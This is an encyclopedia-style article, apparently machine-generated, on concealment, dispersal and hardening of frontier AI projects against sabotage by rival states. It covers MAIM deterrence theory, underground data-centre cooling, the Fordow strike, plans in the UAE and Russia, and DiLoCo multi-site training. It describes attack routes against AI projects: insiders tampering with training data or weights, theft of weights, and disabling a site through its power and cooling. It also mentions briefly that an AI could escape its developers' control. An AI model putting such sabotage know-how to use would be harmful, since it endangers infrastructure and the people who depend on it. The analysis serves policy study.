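# Concealment, dispersal and hardening of AI projects against attack by rival states

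## What a rival can attack and what an AI project must keep

Concealment, dispersal and hardening are ways of protecting an advanced AI project from attack by another state. Concealment hides the project's existence, location, size or purpose. Dispersal spreads its computing over several sites so that no single strike stops it. Hardening uses burial, armor, air defense or backup power and cooling to make a facility more difficult to damage. Much of the debate goes back to 2025, when three authors proposed that great powers could deter one another from dangerous bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage or destroy the projects behind them. The threat works only if the attacker can find the project and break something it cannot run without. Data centers have since become targets in ordinary wars. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks on them in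 the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training sets them. During training, a program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The next stage, post-training, uses less computing but a lot of human labor. Developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, testing it as they go.

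The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do very many simple calculations at once. In a large training run they also have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually packed them onto one site. The biggest sites draw as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. Nearly all of the electricity the hardware uses turns into heat, and cooling takes more power. Epoch AI's default allowance for a company such as Amazon is about a fifth extra at peak, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 megawatts. An attacker could therefore stop the chips without touching them, by disabling the power lines,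 substations or cooling plant, along with the backups.

Large AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Fast construction helps with reconstitution, the rebuilding of a project's computing after an attack, but a project that lost its only large site and had to rebuild on empty land could still wait a year or more.

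Chips fail often in runs of this size, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a record of the unfinished run from which it can restart. A power cut then erases only the work done since the last checkpoint. The finished weights are files that fit on ordinary storage drives. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a specialist in the security of AI models, explains that the weights are the product of everything costly that went into a model, including the computing, the training data and the improvements to the algorithms. A thief who copies the files avoids most of the expense of developing the model.

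Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips. A developer needs many of them to run thousands of copies or to let each copy reason at length before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing during inference. The same data center can train one model and run others, so a strike on it may disrupt both training and inference.

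A project also depends on its staff. Engineers restart failed runs, know the quirks of the code and hold the passwords. A foreign intelligence service can bribe them, blackmail them or break into their phones.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. Glenn Snyder, an American theorist of nuclear strategy, distinguished two kinds in a 1959 monograph. Deterrence by denial makes the opponent expect an action to fail, as when an army is strong enough to repel an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded, as with a threat of nuclear retaliation. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, writes that punishment does more damage but that a state is less likely to carry it out, because its opponent may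 hit back just as hard. Snyder acknowledged that the line between the two kinds is not absolutely sharp.

Yamashita also gives a rough condition, which the political scientist Alexander George worked out, for when a threat should hold:

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Here *p* is the probability that the deterring side responds, *C* is the cost to the challenger, *R* is the damage the challenger expects to suffer, and *B* is the benefit it gains if no response comes. Rearranged, the condition is that *p* must be larger than *B* / (*B* + *C* + *R*). The probability of a response must therefore exceed 50% if *B* equals *C* + *R*, and 90% if *B* is nine times as large as *C* + *R*.

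The formula is crude, but it applies fairly well to sabotage if *p* is the probability that an attack stops the project. Most protective measures work by lowering *p*. When the prize is very large, a small reduction may be enough. In the nine-to-one case, a fall from 95% to 85% makes the gamble look worthwhile.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that states have reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it, and either outcome would put the rivals'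 survival at stake. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and calls the attacks maiming attacks. The clearest trigger it names is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers.

Maiming attacks form a ladder, from the least visible to the most violent:

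1. **Espionage.** Agents read developers' internal messages, break into staff devices and watch facilities.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with training data or weights, make chips fail more often, or steal the weights.
3. **Overt sabotage.** Cyberattacks openly disable a data center or its power plant, or delete code.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
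5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centers at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They model covert sabotage on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and point out that a training run is a good place to hide it. Results are hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing model may look like bad luck.

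Most of the ladder is denial, since it aims to make the project fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), places punishment only at the top rung, where the targets are no longer part of the project. It argues that denial would probably not be enough. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good version, so sabotage may only delay them, and a state that believes it is racing for its survival may accept delays. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They also stress that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. Sabotage can therefore deter even when the victim never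 learns who did it.

The threat requires rival projects to stay, in Hendrycks and Khoja's phrase, "visible and vulnerable". Visibility comes first, because a state must know that a project exists and roughly how advanced it is before it can decide to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM hinges on visibility, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Buildings are easier to watch than progress. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the capacity of some sites from the cooling equipment in satellite images, but that equipment doesn't show what the models there can do.

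Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because they keep billions of dollars of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Critics dispute how much of this an attacker could exploit. A researcher at the RAND think tank argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could rebuild destroyed data centers, move its training elsewhere, spread it out, or put it underground.

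Both attackers and defenders can deter by denial. A state that can reliably wreck a rival's AI project deters the rival from pursuing it, and a state that protects its own project deters others from attacking it. Because each side's success is the other's failure, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their projects, on the pattern of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the AI ecosystem made more resilient. Partial protection also matters, because it changes which threats remain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if projects came to resist hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

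MAIM is still a proposal. Its authors claim that it already describes relations between great powers, but this is contested. As of July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called the lack of a clear American posture on the theft of AI systems and attacks against them a significant gap in strategy.

### What a project may try to keep

"Protecting an AI project" can mean keeping the trained model, the ability to finish the current training run, or the ability to run a model at scale. An attack that destroys one of these may do little damage to the others.

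The trained model is the set of finished weights. An attacker can destroy it only by deleting or corrupting every copy. If a rival steals a copy, the owner still has the model and loses only the lead that came from having it alone.

To finish its current training run, a project needs a sound checkpoint, the training data and code, people who know how to operate them, and enough working chips. If a 100-day run loses its data center on day 60 and no checkpoint is stored elsewhere, the project loses all 60 days of work. If a checkpoint from day 59 survives, the remaining work would take 41 days on an equal set of chips, or at least 82 days on half as many, and it can't begin until the project finds those chips. Quiet tampering also sets a run back, because the developers have to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering began, which may be much older than the latest one.

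Running a model at scale requires enough chips, power and cooling for all the copies its owner wants to use. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a model that is a capable AI researcher. A state that kept the weights of such a model but lost nine tenths of its chips could still run about 1,000 copies, each as capable as before.

The denial window, the period in which an attack could still keep a rival from obtaining or using a capability, therefore depends on the target. An attacker can no longer destroy a trained model once a copy is out of reach. It can interrupt a training run until training ends, and it can disrupt large-scale use for as long as it can reach the chips or their power supply.

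A countermeasure can thus work as intended and still leave the project badly exposed. Copies of the weights in a dozen vaults would survive a missile strike on the data center, but the project would still need computers to run the model. Building a data center underground does not stop an insider from corrupting the training data. A project spread across ten sites can survive the loss of one, but a single piece of malware might reach all ten if they use the same software. How much the exposure matters depends on what the state wants. A state that mainly fears falling behind may be content to keep a trained model, while one that seeks a decisive lead probably has to finish its training runs and use the results on a large scale.

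The main countermeasures line up with attacks and assets as follows, assuming that each works as its designers intend.

| Countermeasure | Attack it answers | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | Missile, bomb and drone strikes on a data center | The current run; use at scale |
| Dispersal over several sites | A strike or power cut that would stop a single site | The current run; part of the capacity for use at scale |
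| Copies of weights and checkpoints | Deletion, corruption or physical destruction of the files | The trained model; the point from which a run can resume |
| Relocation to another country | Attacks on the home territory; the attacker must now strike a further state | The current run; use at scale |
| Computing at sea or in orbit | Strikes on fixed land sites and their power grid | Chiefly use at scale |
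| Stockpiles of chips and equipment | Destruction of chips; a cutoff of new supplies | The ability to finish a run or restore use at scale after a delay |
| Commingling (strategic AI work in facilities that also serve civilians) | Strikes, by raising the civilian harm they would cause | The current run; use at scale |
| Concealment | Espionage and the choice of targets | All three, for as long as the secret holds |

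## Underground and hardened data centers

Hardening ranges from nets on poles to halls deep inside mountains. The light measures cost little and work fairly well against drones. Protection against missiles and heavy bombs requires meters of concrete or tens of meters of rock. Building a large AI data center under that much cover is harder than building most bunkers because the data center has to get rid of an enormous amount of heat.

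### What each measure resists

A net catches a small drone, or sets off its warhead a few meters short of the wall. The distance matters because a blast weakens quickly as it spreads. Engineers compare explosions by their scaled distance,

*Z* = *R* / ∛*W*

where *R* is the distance from the charge in meters and *W* is the mass of explosive in kilograms. Explosions with the same *Z* produce about the same peak pressure. A 50-kilogram warhead, typical of a long-range attack drone, therefore hits a wall 5 meters away about as hard as a 450-kilogram cruise missile warhead does from 10.4 meters, although the bigger blast lasts longer and so does more damage. In practice the missile rarely leaves the defender that distance. It tears through the net, and a delayed fuse can set it off inside the building.

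Concrete stops fragments and the blast of nearby explosions, and thick concrete can stop a drone that hits it directly. Many data centers already have some protection of this kind. *Пора исследовать методы выведения ЦОД из строя и их защиты* (Ramm 2026) describes a common design in which an outer shell surrounds the inner rooms. Ukraine protects the large transformers in its power grid more heavily, using sandbags and gabions against fragments and concrete shelters against drones.

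The main reason to build a data center deep underground is to protect it from penetrating bombs, which have thick steel cases and fuses that delay detonation until the bomb has broken through the roof. A common American type weighs about 900 kilograms and can penetrate nearly two meters of reinforced concrete. The largest, the GBU-57, weighs about 13,600 kilograms and is usually said to penetrate 60 meters, though the depth depends heavily on the material, and hard rock stops a bomb much sooner than soil does.

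| Measure | What it can resist | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Netting and camouflage | Small drones; pilots who steer by sight | Missiles; drones that fly to preset coordinates (camouflage does little against these) |
| Jamming | Drones that need satellite navigation or a radio link | Weapons that navigate by inertial sensors or by matching the terrain to a stored map |
| Interceptors and guns | Drones and cruise missiles in limited numbers; some ballistic missiles | Attacks too large or too fast for the defenses |
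| Blast-resistant concrete | Fragments, nearby blasts, some direct drone hits | Direct hits by large missiles; penetrating bombs |
| Bunkers and shallow mines | Drones and most missiles with ordinary warheads | Penetrating bombs |
| Deep rock | Nearly all conventional weapons | The heaviest penetrating bombs, if they find a shaft; some nuclear strikes |

Hendrycks and colleagues start their discussion of burying data centers from the premise that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver.

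### Getting the heat out

Rock absorbs very little of a data center's heat. Granite conducts about 3 watts per meter for each degree Celsius of temperature difference. If a cavern wall were 20 degrees warmer than the rock 5 meters behind it, each square meter of wall would carry away about 12 watts, and a million square meters would carry away 12 megawatts. A buried 1-gigawatt site must therefore still release nearly all its heat at the surface.

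Many data centers do this by evaporating water. Each kilogram that evaporates at ordinary temperatures takes up about 2.45 megajoules, so the flow needed is

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,450,000 J/kg ≈ 408 kg per second

or about 35,000 tonnes a day. The real intake is higher, because evaporation leaves salts behind and the operator has to drain some of the brine. If the salts can build up to four times their original concentration, the site needs a third more water than it evaporates, about 47,000 tonnes a day.

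Cooling with air alone uses no water but needs very large openings. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, removing 1 gigawatt of heat takes about 66 tonnes of air a second, or 55,000 cubic meters. At a brisk 10 meters per second, that would require some 5,500 square meters of exhaust opening, about three quarters of a soccer field, and as much again for the intake. Small bunkers have blast valves on their air ducts that close when a pressure wave arrives. Fitting them across openings of this size would be a major project in itself.

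Water carries the same heat in much less volume. If the water warms by 10°C, about 24 cubic meters a second is enough. At 2 meters per second, that flow fits through one pipe roughly 4 meters wide, with a second pipe for the return. A designer can therefore keep the openings in the mountain fairly small, but the pipes have to lead to a river, a fjord or the sea, or to fields of cooling towers and fans that stand in the open.

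A bunker can also operate sealed for a while by storing its heat in a water reservoir. This works well for a command post. A 1-megawatt bunker that lets its reservoir warm by 30°C needs about 690 tonnes of water for each day it stays sealed, which fits in a modest tank. A 1-gigawatt data center would need about 690,000 tonnes for a day and about 29,000 tonnes, or more than eleven Olympic swimming pools, for a single hour. A large site could therefore perhaps stay sealed through a short raid, but not through a campaign.

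Moving the power supply underground adds to the heat that the site must remove. Diesel generators turn about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 1 gigawatt inside the mountain would add about 1.5 gigawatts of waste heat, part of it in the exhaust. The generators would also burn about 6 million liters of fuel a day. A nuclear plant avoids the diesel deliveries but gives off about 2 watts of heat for every watt of electricity, which would triple the heat to be removed.

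### Stopping a buried site without reaching it

An underground data center's cooling towers, air intakes, power lines and substations tend to stay on the surface, along with the ends of its fiber cables and its tunnel entrances. An attacker can stop the site by disabling enough of these without damaging the chips underground, which military planners call functional defeat. Chips that lose their cooling shut down within minutes. The checkpoints survive, so the training run can resume once crews repair the surface equipment, but the attacker may strike again while they work.

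Power and cooling are the most important of the exposed parts, because losing either stops everything. A site that loses its fiber cables can't serve outside users, but it can go on training a model if the data is already inside. A collapsed entrance mostly makes it harder to get staff and spare parts in.

Defenders can make functional defeat harder. A site with twenty separate cooling plants can keep running at about three quarters of its capacity after an attack destroys five, provided pipes connect the plants. Storing spare transformers in a tunnel shortens repairs. These measures may be worth more than digging, because the equipment can be very hard to replace.

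*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a visit that its staff and former special forces operators made to a $2 billion AI data center in November 2024. One operator thought that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data center's security lead estimated that getting the site running again would take at least six months, perhaps a year. Many critical components were on back order for years. These are the opinions of a few people about one facility, and the published version redacts the method of attack. The long repair time depends mainly on the wait for parts, which putting the server halls underground would not shorten. Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

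### Fordow

Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is the best available test of deep burial against a heavy penetrating bomb. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom. Outside analysts estimate that its halls are 80 to 90 meters below the surface, deeper than the American GBU-57 bomb is usually said to reach. On June 22, 2025, in the first combat use of the GBU-57, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve on Fordow and two on another enrichment plant at Natanz.

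General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the attack to reporters four days later. The crews aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with concrete shortly beforehand. At each shaft, the first bomb was to break the cap, and the next four were to fall down the open shaft at more than 300 meters per second and send a blast through the tunnels to wreck the equipment. The sixth was a reserve. The planners used openings that the plant needed to operate, rather than relying on the bombs to break through 80 meters of rock.

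American and international officials disagreed about the results. President Trump said that the attack had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild some facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working, but that Iran could be enriching uranium again somewhere within months. At the time, his inspectors had not been inside Fordow since the attack. Most of these estimates describe the whole program, so they are a poor measure of the damage to one plant.

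A gigawatt data center would in some respects be an easier target than Fordow, because it would have far more equipment on the surface. Fordow held about 2,700 centrifuges, which need only megawatts of power, yet it still had ventilation shafts wide enough to aim at. The data center's contents would be less fragile, since most chips survive an abrupt shutdown, while centrifuges spin so fast that vibration or a sudden loss of power can destroy them.

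The attack was also very demanding. American analysts had studied Fordow for about fifteen years. Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defenses before the bombers arrived, and in 2025 the B-2 was the only operational aircraft that could deliver the bomb. To attack an American project inside a mountain, China, which has no comparable aircraft, would have to get bombers across the Pacific and through American air defenses, or rely on missiles with smaller conventional warheads. A Chinese project could be attacked by B-2s, but it would have much stronger air defenses than Iran had. Deep burial therefore probably protects the core of a site against most conventional attackers, though Fordow suggests that even the most capable attacker would look for the shafts and aim at them.

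### The case that burial is impractical

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state seeking an AI monopoly could not protect its project by building underground. They estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as a standard one, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars and divert money from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would raise engineering problems well beyond those of smaller sites. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still attack it, saboteurs could act throughout construction, and rivals could threaten the state's other assets long before the site opened.

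The estimate of construction time looks reasonable, although the paper does not show how it was reached.

Large data centers on the surface take just under two years to build, so three to five times as long would be roughly six to ten years. Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, an oil store 130 meters underground, took about seven years, from the start of work in 2007 to opening in 2014. Such a delay is serious because the field moves so fast. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, it would rise more than a hundredfold in four extra years. Even at half that pace, it would rise about tenfold. The operator could fill the halls with newer chips, but the power supply and cooling would still limit how much computing those chips could do.

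The cost estimate of several hundred billion dollars is harder to accept as an argument against burial in particular, because it mostly reflects a site of many gigawatts, which would be hugely expensive on the surface too. The first phase of the Jurong caverns in Singapore cost about 950 million Singapore dollars, then roughly $760 million, for 1.47 million cubic meters of storage, or about $520 per cubic meter. The Lefdal mine in Norway, which houses a data center, has about 120,000 square meters of floor for an advertised 200 megawatts. At the same density, 1 gigawatt needs 600,000 square meters. With 8-meter ceilings, that is 4.8 million cubic meters, which would cost about $2.5 billion to dig at Singapore's prices. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the price of the first gigawatt of a campus in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion,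 so digging would come to a sixth of that even if it cost twice as much. The true figure for burial would be higher, because this estimate leaves out blast doors, protected cooling and difficult ground. The years of delay are probably a bigger drawback than the expense.

Existing underground data centers show that the idea works on a smaller scale:

- Pionen, in a former civil defense shelter under 30 meters of granite in Stockholm, has backup generators that supply about 1.5 megawatts.
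- Green Mountain's site near Stavanger, in a former NATO ammunition store, has a capacity in the low tens of megawatts and uses cold water from the fjord.
- Lefdal also cools its halls with fjord water. Its 200 megawatts describe what the mine could hold when full, and even that is about a fifth of the computing hardware's draw at New Carlisle, the largest AI site.

Old mines can provide enough space for a large underground data center. A worked-out limestone mine in Kansas City, now a business park, has about 5 million square meters of floor, far more than a gigawatt data center needs. Reusing such a mine would avoid most of the digging and much of the delay, but this one has only tens of meters of rock cover and no nearby fjord to supply cold water. A large project would need deep cover, plentiful cold water and a gigawatt of power in the same place.

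Burying a data center does not protect it from insiders, hackers or saboteurs, and it does not secure the supply chain. Harris and Harris report that most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors, and that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, the small chips that supervise servers even when the servers are off. An underground site would need the same equipment, and because it would take longer to build, rivals would have more time to tamper with the site or attack it before it is finished.

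Burial can change a state's decision to pursue a project even when rivals have other ways to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has three independent ways to stop a project: a missile strike that works 80% of the time, a cyberattack that works 50% of the time, and an insider who succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7), or 93%. If burial cuts the missile strike's chance to 20%, the total falls to 72%. The project would still probably fail, but a state that values success at nine times what it would lose by failing is deterred only if the chance of failure is above 90%, so burial alone would lead it to go ahead. The example is simplified, since real attacks would not be independent.

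Proposals for a protected American project rely less on underground construction. Harris and Harris call for a new gigawatt-scale data center designed for security from the start. They recommend that people with experience of sabotage test the plans, that builders try out defenses on prototypes as small as a single GPU, and that the United States make as many critical components as possible at home. They accept that no data center can be impenetrable. They aim to make attacks difficult enough that the United States can identify the attacker and threaten retaliation, so the hardening would support deterrence by punishment.

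Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that construction might have to begin within months to support training runs in 2026 to 2028. A site that took six to ten years to build would miss those runs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a desert compound for such a project would be easy to see by satellite and easy to attack. They have a point about missiles, because better locks and domestically made transformers mainly protect against covert sabotage.

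### Plans and construction in 2026

Attacks on data centers in 2026 led two governments to seriously consider building them underground. The United Arab Emirates had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Officials began to revise the design after Iranian missiles and drones hit the country, according to a Reuters report that cited six people familiar with the matter and ran in The Straits Times in September. Four of the six expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

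That choice makes sense because storing military data takes little power compared with training a frontier model, so it produces less heat and the mountain site can be small. Cooling the full 5 gigawatts underground would be harder. Evaporative cooling would use about 176,000 tonnes of water a day in a desert country, and air cooling works poorly in the Gulf summer. The mountains of Fujairah are near the coast, though, so seawater might help.

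The UAE's redesign also includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. But the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster near Al Dhafra Air Base, is going ahead at its original site with some added protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Burial was still under study. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that it is also under study for parts of Dubai's new airport.

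Russia's digital ministry approved protection guidance in October, after Ukrainian drones struck data centers belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and others. Antipov (2026), in *Серверы уходят в бункеры. Российский интернет готовится к новой реальности*, sets out its three categories:

| Category | Sites it covers | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more | Preferably underground, in rock or in a bunker |
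| K2 | Sites behind important regional or industry systems, where an outage could last four hours or more | Solid buildings above ground |
| K3 | Corporate sites whose loss would seriously harm individual organizations | Ordinary buildings |

The categories are based on how much an outage would harm the state, not on computing power, so a company's AI training cluster might well fall in K3, however advanced its models, unless the government depended on it. The ministry also advises builders to consider a site's distance from the border, airfields, power plants and major roads. For existing sites, it recommends reducing visibility from the air and adding barriers, anti-drone nets, sensors, jamming, and structures that shield the cooling and power supply as well as the server halls.

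Antipov cites estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10% to the cost of a site, while providers' prices might rise by about 10%. Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm KAMA FLOW gives the same 5 to 10% in *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз* (Nikolaev, 2026) and considers it small compared with the cost of months offline. These figures cover protection against drones and are of little use for estimating the price of a deep bunker. The ministry has not said publicly which recommendations will become mandatory, or by when.

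Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, has discussed building an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel, which could contribute its experience of underground construction. In Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026), a company source described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies at another site and computing spread over several locations. Sources expected the underground center to withstand drones and certain missile strikes. Rostelecom is still working out the project, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026), despite headlines announcing that it would build such sites.

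Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026) reports that on November 12 Russia's digital ministry indicated that it would rather see data centers go underground than abroad, and promised support for construction in the regions by the end of the year, including cheap loans. Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026) estimates that the strikes took out about 115 megawatts of Yandex's capacity. Russia could put all of that underground without exceeding the capacity Lefdal advertises. By late October, however, operators had begun only the much simpler work of hanging anti-drone nets, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

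## Training one model across many sites

Officials in the United Arab Emirates are considering dispersing their AI campus. Dispersal protects a training run only if the sites can all work on the same model. Companies now train single models across sites connected by private fiber, and newer training methods need far less bandwidth. Most of the published evidence on those methods comes from models much smaller than frontier models.

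### Why developers keep the chips together

In the usual method, data parallelism, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. At each step, every group processes its own part of a large batch of data and computes a gradient, which lists how much and in which direction each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. Each step takes seconds, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps or more. No group can start the next step until the averages arrive, so a slow link or a broken chip delays the whole run.

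Large models also don't fit on one chip. Developers split the layers, and even single multiplications, among many chips, which may exchange intermediate results thousands of times per training step. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers. That delay hardly matters once per 10-second step, but thousands of them would slow training severely. Every switch along the way adds more delay, as Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Long-distance training therefore usually keeps this splitting within each site and uses the long links only to average the sites' updates.

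### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, makes the averaging much rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from federated learning, a way of training on data that has to stay on separate devices. One round goes as follows:

1. Each of *k* sites receives the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others. Site *i* ends with weights θᵢ.
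3. Each site sends the difference between its old and new weights, θ − θᵢ.
4. The system averages the differences.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In symbols:

Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights. The inner optimizer works within each site at every step. Douillard and colleagues used AdamW, the standard choice for language models, which sets the size of each weight's change from a running record of its past gradients. The outer optimizer works once per round and treats Δ as if it were a gradient. If it simply subtracted Δ, the new shared model would be the plain average of the sites' models. They got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds:

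*v*(new) = μ*v* + Δ

θ(new) = θ − η(Δ + μ*v*(new))

Here *v* is the accumulated movement, μ sets how much of it persists, and η is the step size. Suppose a weight starts the first round at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the outer optimizer moves the weight to about 0.894, slightly further than either site did, because both sites moved it in the same direction.

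The original tests were small. The main one trained a model of 150 million parameters (weights) at eight sites for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computing and time reached a slightly worse 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. When the sites communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity was only 2.9% worse.

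The savings come with some loss of quality, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and are then averaged. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation.

### How much bandwidth it takes

Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each. One full exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average rates are:

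- exchanging every step: 16 Tbit ÷ 10 s = 1.6 Tbit/s
- exchanging every 500 steps: 16 Tbit ÷ 5,000 s = 3.2 Gbit/s

A data center can buy 3.2 Gbit/s from an ordinary telecom company. A rate of 1.6 Tbit/s needs dedicated optical capacity.

This calculation leaves out several things. If *n* sites pass data to their neighbors in a ring, each must send 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the model's size per exchange. With ten sites the factor is 1.8, which raises the lower figure to about 5.8 Gbit/s.

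An average of 3.2 Gbit/s assumes that data flows all the time, but in basic DiLoCo the sites stop training while they exchange data. At that rate, each exchange would take 5,000 seconds, as long as the training between exchanges, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the pause to 5% of the training time would require 64 Gbit/s. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the pause by splitting the model into fragments and sending them one at a time while training continues.

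Compressing each number that the sites exchange from 16 bits to 4 cuts the traffic between them to a quarter. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's error on held-out data by 0.09%, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

A site that rejoins after a long outage needs the current weights and the inner optimizer's state, which together are about three times the size of the model. For the trillion-parameter model that is 6 terabytes, which takes a little over four hours to transfer at 3.2 Gbit/s if nothing else uses the link. The calculation also leaves out training data, remote checkpoints and the fast internal network that each site still needs.

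### What happens when hardware fails

Basic DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes that wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central program, the syncer. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be one, and gives the others a short grace period. It then combines the fragments it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a learner drops out, the rest keep training. When it returns, it copies the current state from a healthy learner.

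The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested training under simulated chip failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. They measured goodput, the share of chip time spent on useful training. A conventional run that has to stop for each failure achieved 27%, and one that can drop the broken part and continue achieved 58%. Eight decoupled learners reached 88%. With 2.4 million chips, sixteen learners reached 86%, compared with 40% for the better conventional system.

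The failures did little harm to the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under the 1.2-million-chip conditions averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, while a conventionally trained one with no failures averaged 70.1%.

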